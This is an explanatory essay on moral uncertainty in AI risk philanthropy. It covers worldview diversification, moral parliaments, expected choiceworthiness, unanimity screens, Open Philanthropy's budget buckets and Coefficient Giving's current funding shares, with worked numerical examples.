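# Worldview diversification and moral parliaments in AI risk funding

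## Why moral views disagree about AI safety grants, and what a unanimity screen does

Worldview diversification and the moral parliament are two ways to decide how to spend charitable money when the giver is unsure which moral view is right. A funder who practises worldview diversification puts significant resources behind each outlook it finds plausible. In a moral parliament, imagined delegates represent each moral theory in proportion to how probable the giver thinks it is, and together they decide what to do. Moral uncertainty can persist even when nobody disputes the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government that knows exactly how a carbon tax would affect people now and in the future, but doesn't know how to weigh one group against the other.

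Philanthropists concerned with AI risk fund technical safety research, evaluations of what AI systems can do, law and policy work, advocacy, and courses and fellowships that train researchers. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). People who agree on every fact about an AI safety grant can still disagree about whether it does good and how much.

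### How the views come apart

Suppose a $50 million grant lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the grant saves 8,000 lives in expectation. MacAskill and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that malaria nets save a young child's life for about $3,200. At that price, $50 million saves about 15,600 lives. Someone who counts only people alive now or sure to exist would therefore see some value in the AI grant but prefer the nets. Someone who counts all future lives would also include everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born. If that is a trillion people, the AI grant saves about a million lives in expectation, far more than the nets.

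*Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that many other projects rival preventing existential catastrophe in expected value, even for people who care mostly about the far future.

Moral views can disagree about sign as well as size, for example on whether delaying advanced AI is good or bad. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch an AI far more capable than humans if only existing people count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years of life. If the launch carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it gives more expected years of life than never launching whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about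 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to one in three if a successful launch added only 20 years of life. Bostrom treats this as one perspective among several and leaves the view that counts possible future generations for later work, so 97% is not his advice about how much risk to take.

Suppose that a grant pays for a campaign that delays the launch, and that safety researchers use the time to cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Launching at once gives existing people an expected 1,120 years each. With Bostrom's death rates, a one-year delay raises that to about 1,230, while a ten-year delay lowers it to about 990 because so many people die waiting. A delay of just under five years leaves the figure unchanged. A ten-year pause is therefore harmful if only existing people count, but well worth it if all future lives count, since it gives up ten years of a future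 that might last for millions and adds ten percentage points to the chance of having that future. Bostrom cites his own 2003 work for the claim that even very long delays can be best on such a view, provided they lower existential risk.

Suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, can again reverse the judgment of whether the ten-year pause is good or bad. The pause raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 90%. If one in twenty surviving futures contains suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far, known in the field as an s-risk, the pause also raises the chance of that outcome from 4% to 4.5%. On a view that gives little weight to the happy lives in the other nineteen futures, the pause then does more harm than good. The Center for Reducing Suffering passes on a comparison of merely avoiding extinction to buying more tickets in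 a lottery whose possible outcomes include s-risks.

People who focus on reducing suffering can still support AI safety work. A badly built AI could cause enormous suffering, so making AI safer may well be good by their standards. Many suffering-focused writers also decline to oppose extinction prevention, even where their theory taken alone seems to count against it. They want to cooperate with people who hold other values, they expect that working against human survival would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and they are not certain of their own theory.

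### Two standard rules

Funders use "worldview" to mean a set of debatable moral, factual and methodological beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The three positions above concern only what matters morally. A full worldview would also include beliefs about, for example, how soon powerful AI will arrive and how far to trust speculative estimates. A person's credence in a theory or worldview is how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 100%. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, all things considered.

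The simplest way to act on divided credences is to follow the theory with the highest credence and ignore the rest, a rule philosophers call "my favourite theory". *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, applies it to Devon, who is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has 75% credence in a theory on which the experiences of fish don't matter and the fish curry scores 10, and 25% credence in a theory on which a fish's pleasure or pain counts a tenth as much as a human's and the fish curry scores −90. The tofu curry scores 5 on both theories. Under this rule, Devon should order the fish curry, which scores 5 points more than the tofu if the first theory is right but 95 points less if the second is. The advice would be the same if the credences were 51% and 49% and the stakes were a thousand times higher on the less likely theory.

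MacAskill and colleagues think a worse fault of the rule is that its advice depends on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which supports killing one person to save ten, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so the rule favours the killing. She then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each of them 30%. The theory with 40% is now her favourite and the advice reverses, even though both versions of utilitarianism still support the killing.

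Two defenders of the rule, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, proposed counting theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. But this divides theories so finely that nobody has much credence in their favourite. Someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of a rival theory would have to follow utilitarianism, even though the rival versions together have 98%.

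The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, each theory weighted by its credence:

expected choiceworthiness of A = (credence in theory 1 × A's score on theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × A's score on theory 2) + …

For Devon's fish curry that is 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15. The tofu gets 5, so he orders the tofu.

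This rule copies expected utility theory, the orthodox treatment of factual uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a doctor whose patient has a skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it without curing it. Two other drugs are available, and the doctor cannot tell which of them is a perfect cure and which is fatal. If a cure is worth 100, death −100 and relief 90, each of those two drugs has an expected value of 0. She ought to prescribe the first drug, although she knows that it is not the best one.

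MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral doubt differently from factual doubt. Suppose someone wonders whether chickens are persons, and can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience (a factual question) or about what makes anything a person (a moral question). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have reason to spend a great deal on finding out which kind she had before eating chicken. They find that implication bizarre, and their judgment seems right.

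Averaging scores across moral theories requires a common scale, which many theories don't supply. On these theories, only the relative sizes of differences between options are meaningful, so multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its verdicts. But it can change the average. Dividing the scores on Devon's fish-counting theory by ten makes the average 5.25 for the fish curry and about 3.9 for the tofu, which again favors the fish. Devon's two theories can't be rescaled separately like this, because both put the same value on human pleasure, and that fixes their relative scale. Other pairs of theories have no such shared value. MacAskill, whom *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* quotes at length, considers total utilitarianism, on which the sum of welfare matters, and average utilitarianism, on which the average does. Total utilitarianism settles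 almost every decision about population if the two scales are matched on worlds with one person, but average utilitarianism does if they are matched on worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

A lot of AI safety funding depends on a choice of this kind. For the $50 million grant, one seemingly harmless choice is to assume that every view places the same value on saving one living person. A funder who is 99% sure that only existing people count, and 1% sure that all future lives count, then gets an average of 0.99 × 8,000 + 0.01 × 1,008,000 = 18,000 lives for the AI grant. The malaria nets still save about 15,600. So the funder should give the money to AI safety because of a view it thinks is almost certainly false. With larger estimates of the future population, a much smaller credence in that view would be enough. Critics call this fanaticism, meaning that a tiny chance of an enormous value outweighs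 a certain modest good.

MacAskill and colleagues offer two fallbacks for theories without a common scale. The first, for theories that give meaningful quantities, rescales the scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of spread, across the options. The second, for theories that only rank the options, treats theories as voters and gives each option points for its place in each ranking.

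### The unanimity screen

A funder who distrusts this arithmetic can avoid weighing the views by using a unanimity screen, a rule that funds a project only if every moral view considered approves of it (the strict form) or none objects to it (the weak form). A view approves of a grant if it ranks the grant above leaving the money unspent. If each view instead compared the grant with the use of the money it ranks highest, almost nothing would pass.

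The strict and weak screens give different results when a moral view is indifferent to a grant. EA Funds expects a small minority of grants from its new Transformative AI Fund to go to subjects such as digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems can feel anything. On the view that only biological creatures can suffer, a study of suffering in software fails the strict screen because it has no value, but passes the weak one because it does no harm.

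A unanimity screen is attractive because nobody who holds one of the listed views can complain that the funder made the world worse by the standards of that view. The funder also needs neither a common scale nor precise credences, since it only has to judge whether the grant is better than nothing on each view. The screen is related to the philosophical principle of dominance, which holds that an option is preferable if it is better on some theories and no worse on any other. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a diner who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally but thinks that animal welfare might matter, and so should choose the risotto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel principle for people rather than theories, on which an option should be preferred if it is better for each person, taking uncertainty into account.

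But dominance is only a reason to take such an option when there is one, whereas the screen forbids everything else. Options that are unobjectionable on every moral view are also rarer than they look. Giving a large share of one's income to fight poverty seems to be one, since it is permissible on every view and, if the philosopher Peter Singer is right, obligatory. MacAskill and colleagues answer that most people should also have some credence in a view on which spending the money on themselves and their families is slightly better. They therefore weigh the two views by credence and by how much is at stake on each. On their admittedly rough numbers, a person with at least 10% credence in Singer's conclusion should give, and a person with less than 1% may keep the money. A unanimity screen leaves out this weighing, so the slight objection is enough to rule out giving. MacAskill had already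 complained in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) that philosophers were drawing practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically.

Under a unanimity screen, a single objection removes a project, even a mild objection from a view with 1% credence. Adding a view can therefore shorten the list of grants but never lengthen it. The ten-year pause fails because people would die waiting, and work that prevents extinction without making the future any kinder may fail on a suffering-focused view. The projects that survive are those that help keep a safe distance from worst-case risks, a goal that the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests people with diverse views can probably agree on. These projects may be valuable, but the screen leaves out most of what each view ranks highest. The result also depends on whether the funder consults theories or the people who hold them.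 A suffering-focused theory taken alone may imply an objection that its adherents, for the reasons given earlier, would never raise.

Funders often call a grant "robust", meaning either that it holds up across moral views, which is what the screen tests, or that it holds up across possible futures. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for transformative AI to arrive within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different arrival dates. This protects against being wrong about the future, but it doesn't address the objection that the grants aim at the wrong goal. A campaign for a ten-year pause could be equally effective whether transformative AI was otherwise due in 2028 or 2045, but would be a mistake in both cases on the present-people numbers above. An emergency plan for shutting down an AI system that has escaped its developers' control might be welcome on every moral view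 but useful in only one kind of future.

A funder that follows only its favourite theory gives the other views no influence. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness instead, the view that assigns the largest values may determine every decision. A unanimity screen gives every view influence, but only to block grants. The methods in the following cases are meant to give each view some influence over which grants are made, without giving each a veto.

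## Open Philanthropy's argument for splitting money between worldviews

The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was already practising worldview diversification in 2016. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later led it, explains its reasoning in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He argues that large funders should work this way but doesn't say how much money each worldview should get.

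### Hens and bed nets

Karnofsky starts with the case against splitting. GiveWell estimated that about $100 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, prevents the loss of one year of human life. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 years of hen life, or one year for a cent.

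If a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. If a human year counts for 100 hen years, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good. If hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do no good. The two do equal good per dollar only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen years, and it would be a strange coincidence if the right number were close to that.

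One of the two is therefore probably far better than the other, even if nobody knows which. A funder who sees only a 1% chance that the campaigns are 10,000 times better should still expect them to do 100 times as much good as the nets, which seems to mean that the campaigns should get all the money.

Karnofsky writes that Open Philanthropy aims to be risk neutral, which means it tries to maximise the expected amount of good and accepts a high chance of achieving nothing. So he doesn't object that putting all the money into one worldview would be too big a gamble. Investors diversify partly because they can go bankrupt, but a foundation suffers no comparable penalty for a year in which it does no good.

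He objects instead to how heavily the argument relies on the funder's estimates. He thinks that if he reasoned better about the information he already has, any of several worldviews might turn out to be the best one to act on. Each of these worldviews is rejected by intelligent people who know the arguments for it. Some people say that a funder should focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so are more than 99% likely to be misguided, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky replies that such people have left themselves no realistic way of changing their minds. He prefers to treat the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value. He admits he finds this attitude hard to model, and relates it to "cluster thinking", his name for weighing many lines of reasoning together without letting any single one dominate.

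The argument is weakest where it infers that the worldviews have similar expected values because we are very unsure which is best. If one worldview has a 1% chance of being 10,000 times better than the rest, its expected value is far higher than theirs, however unsure the funder is. To avoid this result, Karnofsky has to discount the very large estimates heavily or refuse to average across the possibilities.

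### What diminishing returns can justify

But if the expected values are similar, Karnofsky argues that splitting the money can do more good than concentrating it, because the best opportunities in a small field run out. His rough guess was that spending ten times as much on a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good. He thought some other causes, such as cash transfers to poor people, could absorb a great deal of money before their returns fell much.

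He imagines ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the other nine. If the budget is ten units of money, and one unit spent on an ordinary worldview does one unit of good, then spending one unit on each worldview does 9 × 1 + 5 = 14 units of good. Spending all ten units on the best worldview does only twice as much good as spending one unit on it, or 2 × 5 = 10 units.

An even spread isn't the best the funder can do, however. To find the best split, one needs a curve for amounts between one unit and ten. The simplest curve on which ten times the money always does twice the good is

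good done = *w* × *m*^0.301,

where *m* is the money spent on a worldview, *w* is how good that worldview is per unit at the start, and 0.301 is the power to which 10 must be raised to give 2. The best split is the one where the last dollar does equal good everywhere, since otherwise moving a dollar would help. On this curve, that happens when each worldview's money is proportional to *w*^1.43, where 1.43 is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.301). Raising 5 to that power gives 10, so the best worldview should get ten times as much as each of the others. That is about 53% of the budget for the best one and 5.3% for each of the other nine, and the total good done is about 15.7 units.

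The same calculation gives very different advice if the best worldview is further ahead:

| How many times better the best worldview is | Good from an even spread | Good from spending everything on the best | Good from the best split | Best worldview's share in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 20 | 29 | 40 | 43.4 | 89% |
| 100 | 109 | 200 | 201.7 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 10,009 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 99.998% |

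Giving all the money to the best worldview does more good than splitting it evenly once that worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. At 100 times, the other nine worldviews together should get about 1% of the money, and giving them nothing would reduce the total good by less than 1%. Even that 1% share is partly due to the shape of the curve, which makes the first cents spent on any cause extraordinarily productive, although a real programme has to pay at least one salary before it can do anything.

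The answer also depends heavily on Karnofsky's guess about returns. If ten times the money did five times as much good rather than twice as much, a worldview only five times as good as the others should get about 96% of the budget. In 2016 he thought tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk over the following decade. The foundation now expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI in a single year, so either the field has grown enough to use far more money or the returns have fallen far.

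In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether returns that fall so sharply make the exact split unimportant. Karnofsky answered that a funder can build up a field so that there is more worth funding later, and that every worldview can find some further use for money, even if that use is much less impressive than its best opportunities. The exact split is still largely unimportant when the worldviews have similar value. In Karnofsky's example, the even spread achieves about 89% of what the best split would.

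Mistakes in the funder's estimates can strengthen the case for splitting. Karnofsky also imagines that, unknown to the funder, one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. If each is equally likely to be any of the ten, then on the same curve, putting everything on the apparent best yields about 208 units on average, while an even spread yields about 1,011. The even spread does better because it always puts a tenth of the money on the 1,000-unit worldview, which achieves half the good the whole budget could have done there, whereas the concentrated budget has only a one in ten chance of funding that worldview.

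All this is little help to someone who believes that AI extinction risk has astronomical stakes. In 2018 Karnofsky thought he might eventually come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a count of present lives implies, and he put the chance of this at "easily over 10%". Suppose a funder put that 10% into the formula and assumed that AI safety and malaria nets were otherwise about equally good. AI safety would then be about 100 billion times better in expectation, and the nets would get less than a cent of a $1 billion budget.

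Karnofsky concedes that his expected-value argument holds only for worldviews of reasonably similar value, and that a gap of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. A funder who wants to spend substantial sums on both AI safety and malaria nets must therefore reject the astronomical estimate, refuse to compare the two worldviews on one scale, or find a different reason to split the money.

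### An agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't require a common scale. He imagines that the worldviews belong to different people whose fundamental values no amount of evidence or reflection would reconcile. They negotiate an agreement on how to use their resources behind a "veil of ignorance", meaning that none of them yet knows how much she will have. The philosopher John Rawls popularized the phrase with a thought experiment about choosing the principles of a just society, though Karnofsky notes that his set-up is somewhat different.

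Suppose one of ten people, chosen at random, will receive ten units of money and the others nothing. Without an agreement, the winner spends it all on her favourite cause, which does 2 units of good by her values. Each person has a one-in-ten chance of winning and so expects 0.2 units of good. If they agree beforehand that the winner will spend one unit of money on each person's favourite cause, everyone is certain to get 1 unit of good by their own values, five times what they would otherwise expect. The winner gets half the good she could have had, but the other nine get 1 unit instead of nothing.

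Someone who thinks her cause is a trillion times more important than the others should sign the deal too. For her, the choice is between 0.2 trillion and 1 trillion. The huge numbers that defeated the previous argument cancel out here because each person judges the deal only by her own values. So someone who believes that future generations matter overwhelmingly can have a reason to fund hen welfare and bed nets.

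The agreement still depends on diminishing returns. If ten units of money did ten times the good of one, each person would expect one unit's worth of good with or without the agreement. The split also depends on who is behind the veil and how likely each person is to get rich. Ten people who are equally likely to get rich would agree on an even split, but if nine of them held nearly the same view, most of the money would go to causes those nine favour.

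A more basic objection is that no such negotiation took place. Tuna and Moskovitz already know they have the money, and somebody who is sure of her values may see no reason to honour a promise she never made. Karnofsky thinks acting on such agreements is a good rule of thumb for people of many different moral views, especially when they have no solid way to compare how much good different options do. That is a moral commitment to fairness rather than a proof that splitting the money does the most good.

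He also gives practical reasons. Hiring specialists and learning a field take years, so a foundation that already works in several areas can expand quickly if it changes its mind about which matters most. Economists call this benefit option value. Experience in many causes also makes the foundation useful to donors with different priorities. And when most projects are unlikely to succeed, working on ten very different causes makes at least one visible success more likely, which helps the foundation and others judge whether its methods work.

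These are good reasons to stay involved in a cause, but a few staff and a modest budget might be enough for that. They don't show that each worldview should get a large share of the money. They also apply mainly to big organisations, and Karnofsky doesn't recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

### Buckets of money

In 2018 Open Philanthropy described how it might turn these ideas into budgets. It named three worldviews:

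- The long-termist worldview judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation.
- The near-termist, human-centric worldview judges them by how much they improve human lives over a shorter period, for example the next 50 years.
- The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview uses a similar period but also gives animals substantial moral weight, with most relevant birds, fish and mammals counting at least 1% as much as a human.

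AI safety funding could also make sense under a near-termist worldview. Open Philanthropy notes that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth funding for its benefits to people alive now. If the $50 million AI grant in the earlier example were twice as effective, it would narrowly beat malaria nets on human-centric, near-termist grounds.

The foundation proposed dividing its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants. Each bucket would follow one worldview or serve some practical purpose. Staff would make a long-termist grant if, by long-termist criteria, it was a better use of money than the last long-termist dollar they would otherwise spend. They would no longer need to compare it with a grant to help hens.

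One reason to give up a single standard is that the comparison can depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose a funder has 10% credence in the animal-inclusive worldview and 90% in the human-centric one. If she uses a human life as the unit, a hen is worth at least 1% of a human on the animal-inclusive worldview and nothing on the human-centric one. Weighted by her credences, the average is at least 0.1%, and because helping hens is so cheap, they probably get most of the money. If she instead uses a hen's life as the unit, a human is worth at most 100 hens on the animal-inclusive worldview but an astronomical number on the human-centric one. The average is then astronomical too, so humans get all the money. Open Philanthropy finds the first method more intuitive but has no clear principle for choosing it.

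Some people favour near-term giving because they distrust calculations based on speculation about the distant future. Using such a calculation to decide how much weight their distrust deserves is also unfair to their method, because it assumes that they are wrong.

When setting the shares, Open Philanthropy considered treating the worldviews either as hypotheses, each with some probability of being right, or as separate agents with different goals who must share the money. In one of its examples, the funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's opportunities are 1,000 times as good if B is correct. If the worldviews are hypotheses, B's expected value is 0.2 × 1,000 ÷ 0.8 = 250 times A's, and on the 2016 curve B should get about 99.96% of the money. If they are agents who share the money by credence, B gets 20%. Open Philanthropy expected to settle between these two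 results but gave no formula for choosing the split.

Thinking of worldviews as agents also allows for deals. A long-termist and a near-termist might agree in advance to give the long-termist bucket extra money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing this century turns out to be above some level, and to give the near-termist bucket extra if the risk turns out to be below another level. Each gives up money when it is less useful to her and gains money when it is more useful. Open Philanthropy calls honouring a deal that the two would have made earlier, when they knew less, a "fairness agreement".

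The foundation thought this supported spending more on AI risk. If it was right about how transformative AI would be, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, and few other philanthropists were trying. But it is hard to say what two imaginary negotiators would have expected before anyone had looked into AI, or which thresholds they would have chosen. The people who fill in those details today already know which answers would lead to more money for AI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was "quite unsettled" about how to identify such agreements.

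A related principle concerns what Open Philanthropy called outlier opportunities. A funder should give up a modest and ordinary amount of good according to one worldview if that lets it do a huge and unusual amount according to another. Suppose $100 million is available for cage-free campaigns and GiveWell's charities. The campaigns improve 1,000 years of hen life per dollar, which equals 5 human years if a hen counts 0.5% as much as a human. GiveWell's charities improve one human year for $500, so the campaigns look 2,500 times better. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million human years for $1 million, or 2 per dollar. That is 1,000 times better than GiveWell's usual charities but still less than half as good as the campaigns.

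A funder that maximised expected good on this scale would turn the treatment down. Open Philanthropy has a strong intuition that it should pay for the treatment. The intuition is easy to share, since the hens would lose 1% of the budget and people would gain as much as they normally would from $1 billion given to GiveWell's charities. Open Philanthropy also suggested that the first money spent on any worldview might often be unusually effective, because it pays for staff to find the best grants.

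Open Philanthropy provisionally expected to recommend at least half of its capital for long-termist work and around 10% for "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't rest on exotic or speculative claims. It also wanted to spend at least $50 million a year on policy and another $50 million a year on scientific research, partly to build expertise. The split still depended on judgment. Staff would write down their own credences and preferred allocations and discuss their differences, but the donors would make the final decision.

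### Which worldviews get a bucket

Wiblin worried that the list of worldviews was arbitrary. A funder could just as well have separate categories for people in the 22nd, 23rd and 24th centuries, and if it started from an even split, each new category would increase the share of money going to future people. Karnofsky replied that he feels torn about whether to trust speculative estimates of what hens are worth, but not about how to value the 25th century against the 26th. He separates worldviews where his own intuitions strongly conflict, and he doesn't claim that there is an objective way to draw the lines.

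Under an even split, long-termism's share depends on how Open Philanthropy counts worldviews. Its two distinctions, between near and far and between humans and all animals, produce four combinations, but it merged the two long-termist ones because they recommend nearly the same grants. Long-termism would then get a third of the money, rather than the half it would get without the merger. Sophie had the same problem when she noticed that utilitarianism came in two versions. Dividing the money by credence avoids this, since splitting a worldview in two also splits its credence. Karnofsky told Wiblin that his intuition starts near 50/50 between long-termism and near-termism, but that asking which one he would endorse after much more reflection might move him to 70/30 or 80/20.

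Another complaint is that all three worldviews are broadly utilitarian. They differ on whose welfare counts and how far ahead to look, but in all of them the value of a grant depends on how much good each dollar does. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied that few of her colleagues were wholly committed to utilitarianism. Many other moral theories treat philanthropy as admirable but optional, so they give little guidance on whether to fund biosecurity or farm animal welfare. They do provide rules, such as not misrepresenting your beliefs even to raise more money for a good cause.

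That is a fair description of many theories, but some non-utilitarian views do affect what to fund. Someone who believes companies have no right to expose the public to a risk of extinction without its consent has a reason to fund campaigns against AI development, regardless of how many lives they are expected to save, and a rule against dishonesty does not give that person a share of the budget.

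The three buckets also don't capture every disagreement among people who care about consequences. The long-termist bucket has one measure of success, the odds that civilisation reaches a flourishing and robust state. As the earlier example showed, a ten-year pause in AI development can be good by that measure and bad on a suffering-focused view, or the reverse. Open Philanthropy mentions working to prevent a vast future full of suffering, but regards that as a much narrower target than preventing extinction. A suffering-focused funder would probably ask for a separate bucket.

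### Fixed shares and missed trades

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to giving each cause a fixed amount of money every year. A funder's grants reveal roughly how it values one cause against another. In his example, one year's grants imply that a unit of good in the first cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the second. The next year, the available projects change but the budgets don't, so the new grants may imply a different range. If the two ranges don't overlap, the funder could have done more good in both causes.

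For example, suppose that in the first year an extra $10 million for AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by two in ten million, while the same money spent on nets would save 3,000 lives. In the second year, AI projects are better and opportunities to distribute nets are worse, so the figures are four in ten million and 2,000 lives. Moving $10 million from AI safety to nets in the first year and back again in the second would cut extinction risk by a further two in ten million and save 1,000 more lives, with each cause spending the same total over the two years. A long-termist and a near-termist should both prefer this, so a fixed annual split is wasteful by both their standards.

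Sempere accepts that Open Philanthropy's real system was probably more sophisticated than this. The 2018 buckets held capital that could be saved for later, rather than annual budgets. In the example, the AI bucket could spend $10 million less in the first year and $10 million more in the second, while the nets bucket did the opposite. This would capture the whole gain without any trade. But Open Philanthropy also wanted stable annual budgets, because specialists need to plan and grantees need reliable support. The more it smoothed spending, the more of this gain it would have lost.

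Trading between worldviews would also fix the problem, but Sempere calls this a hack. The rate at which long-termists and near-termists exchange money would depend on things like bargaining skill and stubbornness, which have nothing to do with what is valuable. He would rather the funder decide directly how much it values progress in each cause, then try to make the last dollar equally valuable in all of them. He admits that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative long-term work, but he thinks better ones would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions.

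Spending the $10 million on research seems worthwhile, but it would mostly establish facts, such as how many hens a campaign helps or how much an evaluation of an AI system reduces risk. A funder who is torn might still not learn how many hens equal a human, and she may have no settled answer to discover. The example of the two units suggests that she could be consistent and still have chosen her exchange rate arbitrarily. Sempere's objection is a stronger reason to let money move between years and causes than to abandon separate worldviews.

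### Wanting to make a difference

Some people split their donations because they don't want to risk having achieved nothing, which is a separate reason from diminishing returns. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this motive conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better.

In one example, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is choosing between bed nets and a programme that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks the nets do slightly more good on average, but that each programme has a 50% chance of doing no good at all in the long run. Splitting the money does slightly less expected good than giving it all to nets, but if the two chances are independent, it cuts the risk that his donation does nothing from 50% to 25%. Mustafa is being cautious about what his own donation achieves, since $1,000 barely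 changes how well the world goes overall.

An example shows why this is odd. Without a grant, the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One grant adds 10 either way, and another adds nothing after heads and 21 after tails. The cautious donor may prefer the first grant because it is certain to make a difference. But that grant leaves the world with equal chances of 20 and 10, while the other leaves it with equal chances of 10 and 21. Anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should choose the second.

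The problem gets worse when several donors think this way. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does some small harm. A risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both donors choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives and cause no harm, whereas two safe projects would save four lives and cause two small harms. Each donor may still choose the safe project to avoid being the one whose project fails.

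AI safety funders have many chances to make the same mistake. Two foundations might each choose modest, dependable work over a risky line of technical research, even though together they could have funded two risky approaches, one of which was bound to work. Research projects are rarely linked so neatly, but the benefit to the world still depends on the whole field's portfolio rather than on each donor's.

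This doesn't refute Karnofsky's main arguments. He explicitly rejects risk aversion, and his case for splitting rests on diminishing returns and on fairness between people with different values. He does list as an advantage that working in many causes brings a foundation's actual impact closer to its expected impact. That sounds like Mustafa's motive, but Karnofsky's reason is that a foundation with some successes and failures to study can learn whether its judgment is any good.

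The two positions agree about small donors. Returns fall as the total everyone spends on a cause rises, and another $1,000 will hardly change the value of the next dollar for either nets or AI safety. Mustafa therefore can't use diminishing returns to justify splitting his $1,000. Unless he has another reason to split it, he should give it all to the cause he thinks is better.

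## AI risk in Coefficient Giving's budget

In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected at least half of its capital to go to long-termist work and around 10% to straightforward charity. When it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 it published a new explanation of its policy, this time without percentages. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing looks for evidence and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
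- Global Catastrophic Risk tries to prevent unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit what humanity can achieve.
- Scientific and Technological Progress backs improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
- The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other animals.

AI safety now falls under catastrophic risk. The old long-termist worldview appealed to people who cared about the far future, and the new one can also appeal to someone who just wants to avoid an AI disaster in her own lifetime. The list of worldviews mixes moral views with views about method. A person who cares only about human welfare might choose the first worldview or the third, depending on whether she has more trust in trials of bed nets or in the long record of scientific progress.

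Coefficient Giving generally divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without comparing them all on one scale. It accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard. In the 2018 example, the worldview with 20% credence but far better opportunities would get about a fifth of the money under this policy, instead of nearly all of it. But Coefficient Giving doesn't claim to follow a precise formula, and it might choose differently if it came to think one worldview was overwhelmingly better. The actual shares have to be worked out from its spending.

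### Working out the shares

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Alexander Berger, 2026) puts the total for 2025 at over $1 billion, more than 50% above the previous year. That implies roughly $670 million in 2024, so AI's share rose from about a quarter to about a third.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and growth of the field | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
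| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | over $150M so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $87M | about $100M (inferred) | $1B |
| Everything else, including farm animals | about $385M (inferred) | about $485M (inferred) | no figure |
| Total | about $670M (inferred) | over $1B | about $2B or more |

The inferred figures are rough. The $100 million for GiveWell in 2025 is a third of a three-year commitment. "Everything else" is what remains after subtraction, and it covers medical research, lead poisoning, economic growth and housing policy as well as farm animals.

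Farm animal welfare's share of the budget is the hardest to determine, although the animal-inclusive worldview has had its own place on the list since 2018. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) reports 141 new cage-free commitments but no total spending. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it was significantly increasing its giving to the cause, but gave no amount. An outsider could add up the grants in its public database, but the database generally leaves out money from other donors, and Berger calls it an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work.

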